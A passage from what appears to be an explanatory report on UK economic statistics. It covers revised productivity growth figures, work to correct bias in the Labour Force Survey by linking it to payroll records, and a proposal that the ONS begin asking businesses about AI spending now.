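The new productivity figures support his concern about hours. Taylor reports that output per hour grew by 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019, compared with the ONS's previous estimate of 0.7%. The correction of 0.6 percentage points a year is three to six times the Bank of England's estimate of AI's recent effect, so repairing the labour figures is part of measuring AI.

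The repair of the Labour Force Survey is not finished. The survey is back to about as many interviews as in 2019, but the people who answer may still differ from those who don't. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) describe linking the survey to payroll tax records to look for such a bias. They consider the work to be at too early a stage to use in official statistics.

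Even perfect labour figures would not show what businesses spend on AI, and that information is hard to collect later. The ONS could revise productivity back to 1997 because it had collected data on working hours throughout. It could not do the same for AI spending if it first asked businesses in 2029, since many would be unable to say what they had paid in 2026. The ONS could start a record now by adding a rough question on spending to the business survey that already covers AI, even if it had no staff to analyse the answers for several years.
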